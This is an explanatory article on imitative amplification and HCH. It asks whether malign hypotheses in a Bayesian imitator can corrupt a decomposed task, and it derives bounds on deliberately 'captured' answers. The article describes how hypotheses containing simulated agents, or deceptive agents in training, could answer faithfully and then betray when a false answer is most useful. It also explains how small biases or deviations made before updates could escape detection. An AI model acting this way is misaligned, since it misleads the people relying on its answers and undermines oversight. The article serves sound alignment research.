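# Can amplification with imitated humans be split into steps small enough to survive a limited number of captured answers?

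## What is imitative amplification, and what is a captured answer?

Imitative amplification is a proposed method for building AI systems that can answer questions too hard for any one person. A human works on a hard question with the help of many machine imitations of that human, and a new imitation then learns to give the group's answers. Repeating the cycle should yield more and more capable systems, built at every stage from things the human would have said. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the idea. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls it probably the most straightforward form of iterated amplification, a wider family of methods.

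The method is safe only to the extent that its imitations are faithful. Bayesian prediction is one way of making them, and there are mathematical limits on how often its imitations can go wrong. Those limits still allow some errors, and some people have long argued that some of these errors could be deliberate.

### Prediction by weighted hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to whatever comes next and has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The weights are called the prior before any data arrive and the posterior afterwards. To update the weights, the predictor multiplies each one by the probability its hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales them so they add up to one again.

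Suppose a predictor estimates whether an engineer will approve the next drawing in a pile. It has two hypotheses, a "lenient" engineer who approves 90% of drawings and a "strict" one who approves 30%. Their prior weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the predicted probability of approval is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The engineer approves, and the weights become 0.18 and 0.24, or 0.43 and 0.57 after rescaling. Each approval triples the odds in favour of "lenient", because 0.9 is three times 0.3. After three approvals, the odds have moved from 1:4 to 27:4, "lenient" has 87% of the weight, and the predicted probability of a fourth approval is 0.82.

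A third hypothesis could match "lenient" for the first 500 drawings but give a rejection on the 501st a probability of 1. After 500 drawings, its weight relative to "lenient" would still be the one set by the prior, because data change the relative weight of two hypotheses only if the hypotheses assign those data different probabilities.

A person can set the prior by judgment when there are only two or three hypotheses, but a general-purpose predictor has infinitely many to consider and needs a rule. The usual rule is a simplicity prior, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its weight for each extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced the best-known version in 1964. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) recounts that when this version predicts a sequence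 that some program generates without randomness, the number of wrong predictions never exceeds a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and nobody has found a principled way to pick one.

Solomonoff's prior covers all programs, and no computer can calculate it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives an example that applies the same halving rule only to programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input. This restriction makes the imitator computable, at least in principle.

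### From predicting a human to imitating one

A predictor of a human's answers becomes an imitator when someone uses its predictions in place of the answers. Given a question, the system calculates the probability of each reply the human might give, then returns the most probable one or draws one at random according to those probabilities. A system that does this with weighted hypotheses is a Bayesian imitator. In Cohen and colleagues' design, only the human's actual answers, not the imitator's output, change the weights.

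Their results also assume realizability, which means that one of the hypotheses, called the true hypothesis, correctly describes the human's behaviour. The human need not be predictable, but the true hypothesis must give the right probabilities for what they do.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the set-up with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the imitator weighs about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chooses. It leaves a decision to the agent when the predictions of its leading hypotheses differ too much. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 time steps each, it deferred to the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

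That saves the agent a lot of work, but the recommendations are no better than the agent's own. An imitator is only as capable as the person it imitates, so if an engineer can't judge a whole dam in one afternoon, neither can the engineer's imitator. But the imitator can run fast and in as many copies as the hardware allows. Amplification tries to use that speed and those copies to do what a single imitator can't, much as a firm of ordinary engineers can design something that none of them could design alone.

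### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out a procedure for question answering:

1. The human reads a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the current imitator answers it. The human reads that answer and writes the next subquestion, for a fixed number of rounds.
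3. The human combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. A new imitator trains on the original questions and the final answers, and takes the place of the old one.

The first three steps are amplification. The fourth is distillation, which trains a single model to produce the group's final answer directly, possibly by a quite different method. At the start the copies produce nonsense, so the human can only answer questions that are easy enough to handle alone. The imitator learns those answers. The human can then use copies of it to answer slightly harder questions, which the next imitator learns, and so on.

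Consulting a real person at every step would be slow, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how the human splits questions and combines answers, and use it to generate most of the training data. An imitation can therefore fill every role in the group, including the one that coordinates the rest.

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small algorithmic puzzles. One asks where an item ends up after many repetitions of a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items. The system can find an item's place after 20 shuffles by asking where it is after ten, then where an item starting from there would be after ten more. A short hand-written program split the questions in place of a human. The system learned to solve the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example splits, while the other needed tens of millions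 of solved examples. So the training loop can work when a good way of splitting the problem is known in advance. Because no human took part, the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can split the problems they care about. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the help need not be efficient, because the next imitator has something to learn from if ten copies together do 10% better than one.

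Hubinger describes the cycle using a model, M, and Amp(M), a human answering questions with access to M. Each round trains M to imitate Amp(M). If the process settles, M and Amp(M) give the same answers. M then behaves like a human who can consult M, which behaves like a human who can consult M, and so on without end. Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is like an enormous tree of people, in which the person at the top passes questions to the people below, who pass smaller questions further down, and the answers travel back up.

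Nobody could build HCH exactly, because that would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training. This limit serves as a target, and it appeals to Hubinger because it consists entirely of humans, whom one can choose and instruct. A real system would be a finite tree with a predictor in place of each human, and its answers would reflect those humans' good sense only as far as the predictions were right.

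*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post, announced Cohen and colleagues' results on Bayesian imitation. The first commenter suggested using this kind of imitator to run a faithful simulation of HCH, but added that an excess risk that is tolerable in one imitated human may be far too high in a tree of many, and that the margin of error might have to shrink in proportion as the tree grows.

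### Hypotheses with agents inside them

Some programs that predict a human well may do so because they simulate beings who are trying to predict that human. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists several programs that would predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and the room; another simulates the entire universe from its beginning and picks out the typing; another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have their own reasons for simulating this one. A simplicity prior of Solomonoff's kind counts a program's length and ignores its running time, so a simulation of a whole universe with short laws of physics can outweigh a detailed model of one person. If the inhabitants of such a simulation work out that their output feeds somebody's predictions, they have a motive to predict accurately while accuracy increases their program's weight, and to predict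 falsely once a false prediction would bring about something they want. They can arrive at this plan by reasoning, so it doesn't have to be written into the program and adds nothing to its length. How much weight such programs would have is in dispute; *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that beings inside a program could not compute the universal prior they are supposed to exploit.

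A malign hypothesis predicts the human correctly until the agent reasoning inside it can gain by predicting wrongly on purpose. Until it deviates, it resembles the third hypothesis about the drawings because it has agreed with the true hypothesis on every answer, so past data gives no evidence against it.

A captured answer is an answer from the imitator that a malign hypothesis has determined and that the human would not have given. If a malign hypothesis holds most of the weight but predicts what the human would have said, the user gets the right answer, and the answer is not captured. If the real engineer would have misread a table, an imitator that misreads it in the same way is imitating correctly. An imitator may also be wrong because its leading hypotheses are crude, as "lenient" and "strict" surely are. Those errors occur wherever the crude model is poor, whereas an agent inside a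 malign hypothesis can wait for the question on which a false answer is most useful to it, and can make its false answers fit together.

### A dam and a thousand calls

Suppose a city has a design for a dam above the town and wants to know whether it is safe to build. The file runs to hundreds of pages of drawings, flood records and soil tests. The city's only engineer is competent and honest but doesn't have time to check it all. A Bayesian imitator has learned from several thousand of the engineer's past answers. Christiano and colleagues discuss the similar tasks of finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document and comparing two designs for a transit system. In the document example, nobody at any level has to read the whole document, because each participant looks only at the parts that a particular question requires.

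The imitated engineer answers the city's question after 1,000 calls. A call is one question to one copy, along with everything the copy writes in response, including any subquestions and the answer it passes back. In a simple arrangement, the copy at the top receives the question "Is this design safe?" and splits it into 27 topics, such as whether the spillway can carry an extreme flood or whether water will seep under the foundations. Each topic goes to another copy, which splits it into 36 narrow checks. That makes one call at the top, 27 in the middle and 972 at the bottom.

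One narrow check might be whether the rock beneath a certain borehole is tight enough, given the test log. The log shows that it leaks, so the real engineer would answer no. A malign hypothesis with enough weight at that moment predicts yes, and the imitator returns yes. The effect on the verdict depends on the arrangement. The copy in charge of seepage may have 35 other checks, several of which point to leaking rock, and may ask again. Or it may have no other source on that stretch of the foundation and pass the error upwards. If the captured answer is the one at the top, the city builds an unsafe dam even if the other 999 answers are correct.

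Distillation would make this worse, because a new imitator trained on such verdicts would produce the next one in a single call. The example therefore keeps the 1,000 calls separate.

Under certain assumptions, malign hypotheses can capture only a limited number of answers, because each detected deviation reduces their weight. Can a large task be divided among many imitated humans so that no single answer is dangerous and the limited number of captured answers cannot together cause a catastrophe?

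Nobody has published a finished scheme that claims to do this. The parts come from a 2018 forum exchange, the 2021 debate over Cohen and colleagues' theorem, and Christiano's writings on learning with guarantees about total error, on combining unreliable agents to make them more reliable, and on settings where no single decision matters much. The dam and its numbers are an illustration and appear in none of those works.

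## Why can a malign hypothesis deviate only a limited number of times?

A malign hypothesis loses weight for a false answer only if the imitator receives the human's answer to the same question. In the simplest case, the city's engineer answers every question after the imitator does, and the imitator updates its weights before taking the next one. Nobody would use this arrangement in practice, because it saves the engineer no work. But it gives an exact limit on the number of deviations, and the limits for more useful arrangements build on it.

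Suppose also that every question has a yes-or-no answer and that the engineer is deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same question in the same circumstances. Each hypothesis then predicts a single answer with certainty. One wrong prediction therefore permanently reduces a hypothesis's weight to zero, which never happens to the true hypothesis because it is never wrong.

Rescaling the weights after each update doesn't change their ratios, so we can skip it to simplify the arithmetic. The true hypothesis then keeps weight δ throughout. If all the other hypotheses are malign, the total surviving weight starts at δ + ε and never increases.

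So one malign hypothesis can capture at most one answer. But there may be an astronomical number of malign hypotheses, and each can capture a different answer.

### Following the majority

An imitator that returns the most probable answer gives the answer predicted by the hypotheses that hold most of the surviving weight. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) analyses this rule and several variants. When all n hypotheses start with equal weights, the rule is the halving algorithm, which makes at most log₂ n mistakes, provided one of the hypotheses is always right.

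The same reasoning works with unequal weights. The imitator gives a wrong answer only if the hypotheses behind that answer hold at least half of the surviving weight. The engineer's answer then eliminates all of them, so each captured answer removes at least half of what was left. After k captured answers, the surviving weight is at most (δ + ε)/2ᵏ. It is also at least δ, because the true hypothesis always survives. Therefore

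k ≤ log₂(1 + ε/δ).

If seven malign hypotheses each have the same weight as the true one, the ratio of malign to true weight is 7 and the limit is log₂ 8 = 3 captured answers. To capture three, four of the seven must deviate together on one question, then two of the remaining three on another, then the last one alone. These deviations produce ties of four against four, two against two and one against one, and every tie must break in favor of the malign answer. If all seven deviate together, they capture one answer and are then eliminated. If they deviate one at a time, the first six are outvoted and only the last can capture an answer, by winning a tie. The limit therefore covers even the best-coordinated pattern of deviation, and most patterns capture far fewer answers.

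Littlestone and Warmuth assume nothing about where the questions come from, so the limit holds even for the worst possible sequence. They also show that no deterministic rule can do better in general. If the questions can divide eight hypotheses into "yes" and "no" groups in every possible way, no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than three mistakes whichever of the eight is true. A designer can lower the limit for one hypothesis by giving it more weight, but this raises the limit for the others, and the designer doesn't know which one is true.

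### Drawing an answer at random

An imitator that draws its answer at random in effect picks one hypothesis, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. If hypotheses that are wrong about the current question hold a fraction f of the surviving weight, the chance of a captured answer is f. The engineer's answer then refutes every hypothesis that predicted otherwise, so a fraction 1 − f of the weight survives. This happens even if the imitator drew the true hypothesis and answered correctly.

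Over T questions the surviving fractions multiply. Their product is the final weight divided by the initial weight, and the final weight is at least δ:

(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_T) ≥ δ/(δ + ε).

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−ln(1 − f₁) − ln(1 − f₂) − … − ln(1 − f_T) ≤ ln(1 + ε/δ).

Since −ln(1 − f) is at least f, the sum f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T has the same upper bound. This sum is the expected number of captured answers, and the bound is the deviation budget, B = ln(1 + ε/δ).

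Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, used the same step from a product of fractions to a sum of logarithms to bound the mistakes of this kind of random draw. Littlestone and Warmuth proved a version in which later questions may depend on the imitator's earlier answers. Amplification needs that version because a copy writes its next subquestion after reading the previous subanswer.

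A random draw has a smaller limit on mistakes than a majority vote because malign hypotheses can deviate in whatever pattern is worst for the rule being used. When just over half of the weight deviates, a majority vote is certain to be wrong, while a random draw is wrong only about half the time. If the true hypothesis were instead drawn at random from the prior, the majority vote would make the fewest mistakes on average, as Haussler and colleagues point out.

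Both rules use the weight of all the hypotheses. An imitator that follows only its heaviest hypothesis has far less protection. Suppose that a million malign hypotheses are each slightly heavier than the true one and that each deviates on a different question, the heaviest first. Each captures one answer and disappears, and the next heaviest takes its place. Together they capture a million answers, whereas a random draw would allow about 14 in expectation. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen wrote that the limit on errors grows with the logarithm of the true hypothesis's inverse weight for full Bayesian prediction, but with the inverse weight itself for an imitator that follows only its heaviest hypothesis.

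### Harmless wrong hypotheses

A real imitator would also contain many hypotheses that are wrong without being malign, like "lenient" and "strict". These greatly raise the limit on errors of all kinds. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give that limit as ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's share of the whole prior, and warn that every unnecessary hypothesis takes weight away from the useful ones. In the 2021 thread, Christiano put the prior weight of a correct model of a human at probably less than 2^(−10¹⁴), which would permit about 70 trillion errors.

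Captured answers obey the smaller limit, at least when the imitator draws at random. Let M be the surviving malign weight, m the part of it that deviates on the current question, and H the surviving weight of the harmless hypotheses. The chance of drawing a deviating malign hypothesis is

m/(δ + M + H),

which is no greater than m/(δ + M), the chance if the harmless hypotheses did not exist. They take up some of the draws and do nothing to protect a malign hypothesis from elimination. The earlier proof, applied to δ + M alone, then gives an expected number of captured answers of at most ln(1 + ε/δ), however many harmless hypotheses there are. The other errors, up to 70 trillion of them, are the ordinary mistakes of crude models.

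A majority vote has no such guarantee. Suppose that on some hard question, harmless hypotheses with 45% of the weight are wrong, and malign hypotheses with 6% give the same wrong answer. That answer wins with 51%, even though the malign hypotheses that tipped the vote hold little of the weight. The halving argument still limits the total number of wrong answers to log₂(1/w), but the number of captured answers can exceed log₂(1 + ε/δ). A random draw is therefore the better rule to reason about, even though a majority vote makes the calculations simpler.

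### A prior ratio of 2¹⁰⁰

In the same thread, Christiano gave significant probability to the malign hypotheses together having at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) times the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

Even so, with only true and malign hypotheses present, a majority vote allows at most 100 captured answers. A random draw allows ln(1 + 2¹⁰⁰), or about 69.3, in expectation. How near the malign hypotheses come to these figures depends on how they spread their deviations:

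| Share of surviving weight that deviates each time | Captured answers, majority vote | Expected captured answers, random draw |
|---|---|---|
| All malign hypotheses at once | 1 | about 1 |
| Half | 100 | 50 |
| One hundredth | 0 | about 69, spread over some 6,900 questions |

The figure of 69 is an average, so the actual number could be higher by chance. Littlestone and Warmuth show that the probability of exceeding the limit, B, by half is at most e to the power of −B/12, or about 0.3% for more than 104 captured answers. The probability of exceeding twice the limit is below one in ten billion. Their proof assumes that the questions are chosen without regard to the imitator's answers, so it doesn't apply directly to amplification.

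The budget for captured answers covers the imitator's whole lifetime. If it were all used on the dam, 69 captured answers would be about 7% of the 1,000 calls, but over a million calls they would be only 0.007%. The malign hypotheses can produce either case, because a million correct answers would use none of the budget. A good record therefore gives no assurance about the next hundred answers, all of which could be captured under a majority vote.

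### When the human's answers vary

Real engineers are less predictable than this. An engineer might accept a borderline soil test on six days out of ten. The true hypothesis then gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, a malign hypothesis might give it 0.65, and no single answer refutes either. Cohen and colleagues note that learning by elimination is impossible with a human like this. Wrong hypotheses instead lose weight gradually.

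The usual measure of how fast they lose it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the human says yes with probability p and a prediction gives yes a probability of q, the divergence is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Each answer from the human multiplies the odds in favour of the true probabilities by some factor, and D is the average logarithm of that factor. D is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, D is about 0.02, so it takes about 50 answers for the odds to improve by a factor of e (about 2.7).

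The classical result is that the divergences between the human and the imitator, added up over all questions, come to no more than ln(1/w) in expectation. With only true and malign hypotheses, that is B again. The proof has two steps:

1. The imitator's probability for any sequence of answers is a weighted sum of the probabilities given by its hypotheses. It is therefore at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives to that sequence, a property that Rathmanner and Hutter call dominance. So the logarithm of the true probability divided by the imitator's can never exceed ln(1/w).
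2. The average of that logarithm is the divergence for the whole sequence. By the chain rule, which Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out, this equals the sum of the expected divergences for the separate questions.

The budget is the same number as before, but it no longer limits how many times the hypothesis can deviate. Moving an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 uses up 0.0204 of the budget. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.51 uses up 0.0002, about a hundredth as much for a tenth of the shift. A budget of 69.3 is therefore enough for about 3,400 of the larger shifts, which add up to 340, or about 346,000 of the smaller ones, which add up to 3,460. Even smaller shifts would add up to more.

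There is a limit on the total shift, though it grows with the number of answers. Write d for the shift |p − q| on one question. Pinsker's inequality states that D is at least 2d². *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* lists an equivalent squared distance among those whose sum the budget limits. The squares of the shifts therefore add up to at most B/2 in expectation. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, T numbers whose squares add up to a given amount have the largest sum when they are all equal. The expected total shift is then at most

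√(TB/2).

For B = 69.3 this gives:

| Answers | Largest total shift | Average shift per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 186 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 589 | 0.059 |
| 1,000,000 | about 5,900 | 0.0059 |
| 100,000,000 | about 59,000 | 0.00059 |

A shift of 0.0059 means that about six answers in a thousand differ from those the human would have given. Over a million answers, malign hypotheses could change about 5,900, compared with 69 if the human were deterministic. The rate falls towards zero as the imitator gives more answers, but the total number of changed answers has no upper limit. Harmless hypotheses don't raise these figures, because their weight only dilutes the malign shift.

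Malign hypotheses could come close to this limit. Suppose one starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the true hypothesis, the engineer is equally likely to answer yes or no to every question, and the malign hypothesis adds 0.0059 to the probability of yes each time. The true hypothesis gains about 0.00007 in log weight on the malign one per answer, so it needs about a million answers to catch up. Until near the end, the imitator follows the malign hypothesis almost exactly, and no single answer looks unusual.

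Rathmanner and Hutter summarise the result for unpredictable sources as, roughly, a finite expected number of errors. This overstates the result for the present purpose, because the finite quantity is a sum of squared distances. In the 2021 thread, Cohen warned against assuming that results for deterministic humans carry over easily, since probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. A similar distinction applies to ordinary prediction errors. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that Solomonoff's predictor makes finitely many errors if a predictor that knows the true probabilities would make finitely many. Otherwise, it can make more errors than that predictor, with the excess being of square-root order.

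The growth with √T depends on the human being truly undecided. Where the engineer is nearly sure, small shifts use much more of the budget. Raising a probability from 1% to 2% uses more than 15 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Suppose the engineer would call the leaking rock under the dam tight only once in a thousand times. An imitator that gave this answer a probability of 99% would use 4.6 of the budget each time, so it could do this only about 15 times. The number of flagrant falsehoods on clear questions is therefore limited. Slight biases on questions of judgment can still accumulate, and a dam's safety file contains many such questions.

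### What the limit assumes

All of these results need realizability, meaning that some hypothesis describes the human correctly. This true hypothesis keeps the surviving weight from falling below δ, and without it there is no such floor. Christiano's essay *Online guarantees and AI control* describes how a predictor could exploit this. It might predict some trivial detail better than any human could, and earn a "point" each time. Whenever someone relied on it for an important decision, it could make a completely wrong prediction, lose a point, and still have a respectable overall score. A hypothesis can earn such points on average against one that is only nearly right, but not against one that gives the right probabilities.

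Littlestone and Warmuth's main algorithm accepts a weaker limit on mistakes so that it can handle imperfect hypotheses. When a hypothesis makes a mistake, the algorithm multiplies that hypothesis's weight by a fixed fraction instead of zero. A nearly correct hypothesis therefore keeps some weight after an error, but so does a malign one. If the best of n hypotheses makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most a constant times (log n + m) mistakes.

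Realizability doesn't require a list of all possible programs. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that an inductor restricted to programs of limited length and running time still has a similar limit on its total mistakes relative to the programs it includes.

The derivation also assumes that the human answers every question and that the imitator updates before it answers another. *Online guarantees and AI control* explains that losses grow only with the logarithm of the number of predictors because, once the right answer is known, the learner can score every predictor, including those it did not follow. A learner that can judge a predictor only by trying it out may have to try each in turn, so its losses can grow in proportion to the number of predictors. A malign hypothesis is not penalized for deviating on a question that the human never answers. If the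 imitator answers a thousand questions before the first update, one malign hypothesis can capture all thousand answers and be penalized only once.

Finally, the imitator must calculate its weights exactly. Any trained predictor is an approximation, and Li and Teng examined how much error this can add. If the predictor's average total loss exceeds that of the exact Bayesian one by at most η, the limit on its summed squared error gains an extra term of order η/w, which they proved is unavoidable in the worst case. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and η as small as 10⁻²⁰, η/w is about ten billion. The term can be this large because a predictor can be badly wrong about sequences to which the exact one assigns very low probability, with little effect on its average loss. If the true hypothesis has a tiny prior weight, the human's actual answers may form such a sequence. Averaged over possible humans according to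 the prior, the extra error is only of order η, so an approximate imitator could do well in general and still have no useful limit on its error for the particular engineer it imitates.

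## How large is the prior ratio likely to be?

Nobody has measured ε/δ, the weight of the malign hypotheses relative to the true one, or knows how to calculate it for a realistic imitator. The debate is mostly about program length, because a simplicity prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit. If the shortest malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. The base-2 logarithm of ε/δ is therefore a gap measured in bits. The gap is negative if the true hypothesis outweighs all the malign ones together, and if it is positive, it is also roughly the limit on captured answers under a majority vote.

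### How a malign program could be shorter

Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that simulated beings could control many of the important predictions made with Solomonoff's prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* fills in the argument. A program that predicts the city's engineer by simulating a universe needs the laws of physics and a bridge rule, which picks out the engineer's answers from everything else in that universe. The laws may be short, but the bridge rule is long because it has to single out one person on one planet. A malign program can avoid most of that length by leaving the work to intelligent beings:

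1. The program runs a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would be enough for the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules), a suitable starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. Xu's range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.
2. The beings discover that their physics is simple, and infer that programs containing them carry weight in other people's predictions.
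3. They find places in their universe that a short rule would read from and that they can control.
4. They work out which streams of data other civilizations feed into such predictors before important decisions, choose some of these streams, and write them in those places.

The beings save bits in the fourth step by ignoring streams that nobody uses for an important decision, and predictors whose programming language makes the beings' universe long to describe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together these factors concentrate the beings' weight by 10⁹ to 10¹², saving 30 to 40 bits. A plain simulation of the engineer doesn't use the fact that somebody is relying on the predictions, so it doesn't get this saving.

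All these figures are guesses, and the argument also needs the beings to understand the predictor that contains them. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* replied to doubts about this that algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency, so the beings could run a much better one than the predictor does. Xu notes that penalizing slow programs might still help, because a civilization takes a long time to evolve and study its physics. But Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Xu's post, thinks the danger extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any powerful predictor that favors simple explanations of its own inputs and can reason about which universes are likely to contain life.

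### Is the honest part shorter on its own?

Cohen's main objection is that a malign program must both compute the truth and decide when to depart from it. The part that computes the truth would be an honest program by itself, and it should be shorter than the whole. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen therefore gave a negative number as a best guess for the gap.

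Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. For example, a full description of the engineer might take a trillion bits, but a much shorter program might be able to produce it. A malign program might work like this, with beings who start from simple physics and reason their way to an accurate model of the engineer.

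Cohen could answer that an honest program can use the same reasoning as the beings. Christiano agreed that whether it can is the crucial question, and said that if the reasoning could always be moved into an honest program, choosing the shortest program would be safe. But the beings' reasoning may not exist as a separate piece of code that someone can copy. It may appear only after the simulated universe has run for billions of years, and an honest program would then need extra instructions to find the beings' beliefs and report those instead of what the beings choose to write. Cohen's objection is therefore strong only when the reasoning is easy to isolate.

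Christiano thought even a tiny difference in model length could matter. For models of a trillion bits, he would not be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. He would be more surprised if the two lengths agreed that closely, unless a model's skills were very cleanly separated from its goals.

Cohen also asked whether, if a malign program can beat the true one, a second malign program could beat the first, and so on without end. Christiano answered that the first malign program wins by replacing a bad simplicity prior with a better prior, which lets it infer the truth from less data. He said a second program would have no similar improvement left to make.

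In the same thread, Hubinger gave a different reason for a gap. Two agents may share the same planning machinery and differ only in their goals, so their lengths differ by roughly the difference in length between their goals. A deceptive agent will behave well during training with almost any goal, so its goal can be very short. An honest agent needs the right goal, which may take many bits to specify. Kosoy replied that a reward for accurate prediction isn't complicated. This is a good answer for an imitator, whose whole task is to predict what somebody will say. Hubinger's argument is stronger for an agent that must pursue everything people value.

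### Sampling the important worlds directly

Cohen's 2021 post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* makes the honest alternative more specific. A program could search possible worlds for data that matter to important decisions and sample from those data itself. It would get the same saving as the beings without any risk of betrayal. In the comments, Cohen estimated the cost of each step:

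| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 |
| The program has not produced any output before then | 18 |
| The beings guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| They decide to write out important data | 15 |
| They decide to betray the predictor | 5 |
| Total for the malign program | 96 |
| Honest program that samples important data directly | 30 |

The honest program is an estimated 66 bits shorter, which gives malign programs of this kind about 10⁻²⁰ of its weight. The estimates are very uncertain, though. Cohen's range for the third step alone is 18 to 150 bits.

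The third step takes many bits because the beings never see the program's output. Cohen pointed out that for every program that turns one of their signals into a 1, an equally short program turns it into a 0. Christiano replied that this ambiguity also halves the weight of the intended model, so the ratio stays the same, and that the beings could send their message through many channels at once. A program could also search for worlds where somebody had built a signal in order to be found, which would replace the first three steps and much of the fourth. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, and tentatively estimated that searches for such signals are within 8 to 15 bits of searches for important data.

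If the malign program had the full 15-bit advantage there and lost no bits elsewhere, the gap would be 15 bits and a majority vote would allow 15 captured answers. Christiano thought the malign program's advantage was much larger, and called the quantitative question "a blow-out". His main doubt was whether any advanced civilization would want to do this. The motive need not be strong, since a 1% chance that a civilization tries reduces the advantage by only about 7 bits. Cohen objected that sensible agents don't act on a remote possibility just because a coin flip selected it, and that the argument repeatedly assumes the beings act against their good sense, subtracting only a few bits each time.

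Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*), apply the comparison to imitators of humans. They argue that a program that samples directly from any distribution of "important and exploitable" worlds is simpler than one that first has to produce beings who sample from it. The beings would also have to be willing to carry out the scheme despite the resources it would take and despite never learning whether it worked. The long bridge rule gives the beings no advantage, because they too must find the right person in the right world.

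Christiano had answered much of this in 2021. The beings choose only among predictions worth influencing, so the number of bits needed to specify one is the logarithm of the number of such predictions, or about 40 bits for a trillion. A direct sampler gets the same saving, so the result depends on whether "important" is easier to program than a universe in which beings work out what is important. Cohen and Hutter assert that it is, but give no calculation. To pick out important predictions, a program has to recognize decisions and their consequences in worlds of every kind. Christiano expected that the beings could usually exploit a simpler rule, such as reading from the highest-energy events in a universe.

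Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger when the honest part already exists separately. They consider a neural network in which one part imitates the human and another part, an agent with its own goals, decides whether to pass the imitation on. During training the agent must always pass it on, and "a rock could do that", so they argue that training should replace the agent with something simpler or more useful. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive.

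### Would a high ratio mean that we live in a simulation?

Cohen and Hutter add that if beings who broadcast data were the simplest explanation of an imitator's observations, we should believe the same about our own. Kosoy had argued similarly in the 2021 thread that the prior ratio shouldn't be large unless the laws of our universe are much easier to compress as part of a malign simulation. In that case, we almost certainly live in such a simulation, and AI is a minor worry, because the simulators will probably switch the simulation off once the part they care about is over.

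Kosoy later retracted the inference that a high ratio means we live in a simulation, after Christiano pointed out that the saving can come from the bridge rule. A malign hypothesis can explain why a predictor's data come from the place where an attack would benefit the attacker, even if the simulation explains nothing about physics. Christiano thought the shortest program for predicting well might reason about which parts of reality matter, but that this gives people no reason to think reality works that way. A prior can therefore favor malign hypotheses very strongly without implying anything about whether we live in a simulation.

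Kosoy accepted this and proposed changing the prior so that long bridge rules are no longer a disadvantage. The new prior draws a program from Solomonoff's prior and passes its output through a randomly wired machine with many internal states. The program supplies the physics, and the machine supplies the bridge rule. Every hypothesis then has ample room for its bridge rule, so a malign hypothesis gains little by shortening its own.

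Christiano had tried something similar and run into the problem that a "giant" universe could run every possible computation and use the free allowance to select whichever one it needed. Kosoy calculated that this would be unlikely. To select a program n bits long, the random machine must contain a particular smaller machine whose size grows with n. If the random machine has m states, with m much larger than n, the chance that it contains this smaller machine is roughly m⁻ⁿ, far below the 2⁻ⁿ that the program would receive directly.

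That answers one objection, but the proposal is still a sketch. Christiano worried that any other flaw in the prior would give attackers something to exploit. Kosoy was more optimistic and expected many flaws to change ε and δ by similar amounts, because beings who evolved in universes that a flawed prior favors would tend to share the flaw. Christiano preferred to build predictors that could notice whatever the beings inside their hypotheses had noticed, but gave no algorithm for this.

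### From program lengths to captured answers

These views give very different deviation budgets. The table assumes that Cohen's 66 bits determine the whole ratio and that the human always gives the same answer to the same question.

| View | Gap in bits | Most captured answers, majority vote | Limit on expected captured answers, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's estimates | −66 | 0 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
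| Equal weights | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Christiano's example | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| One millionth of a trillion-bit model | 1 million | 1 million | about 693,000 |
| 0.01% of a trillion-bit model | 100 million | 100 million | about 69 million |

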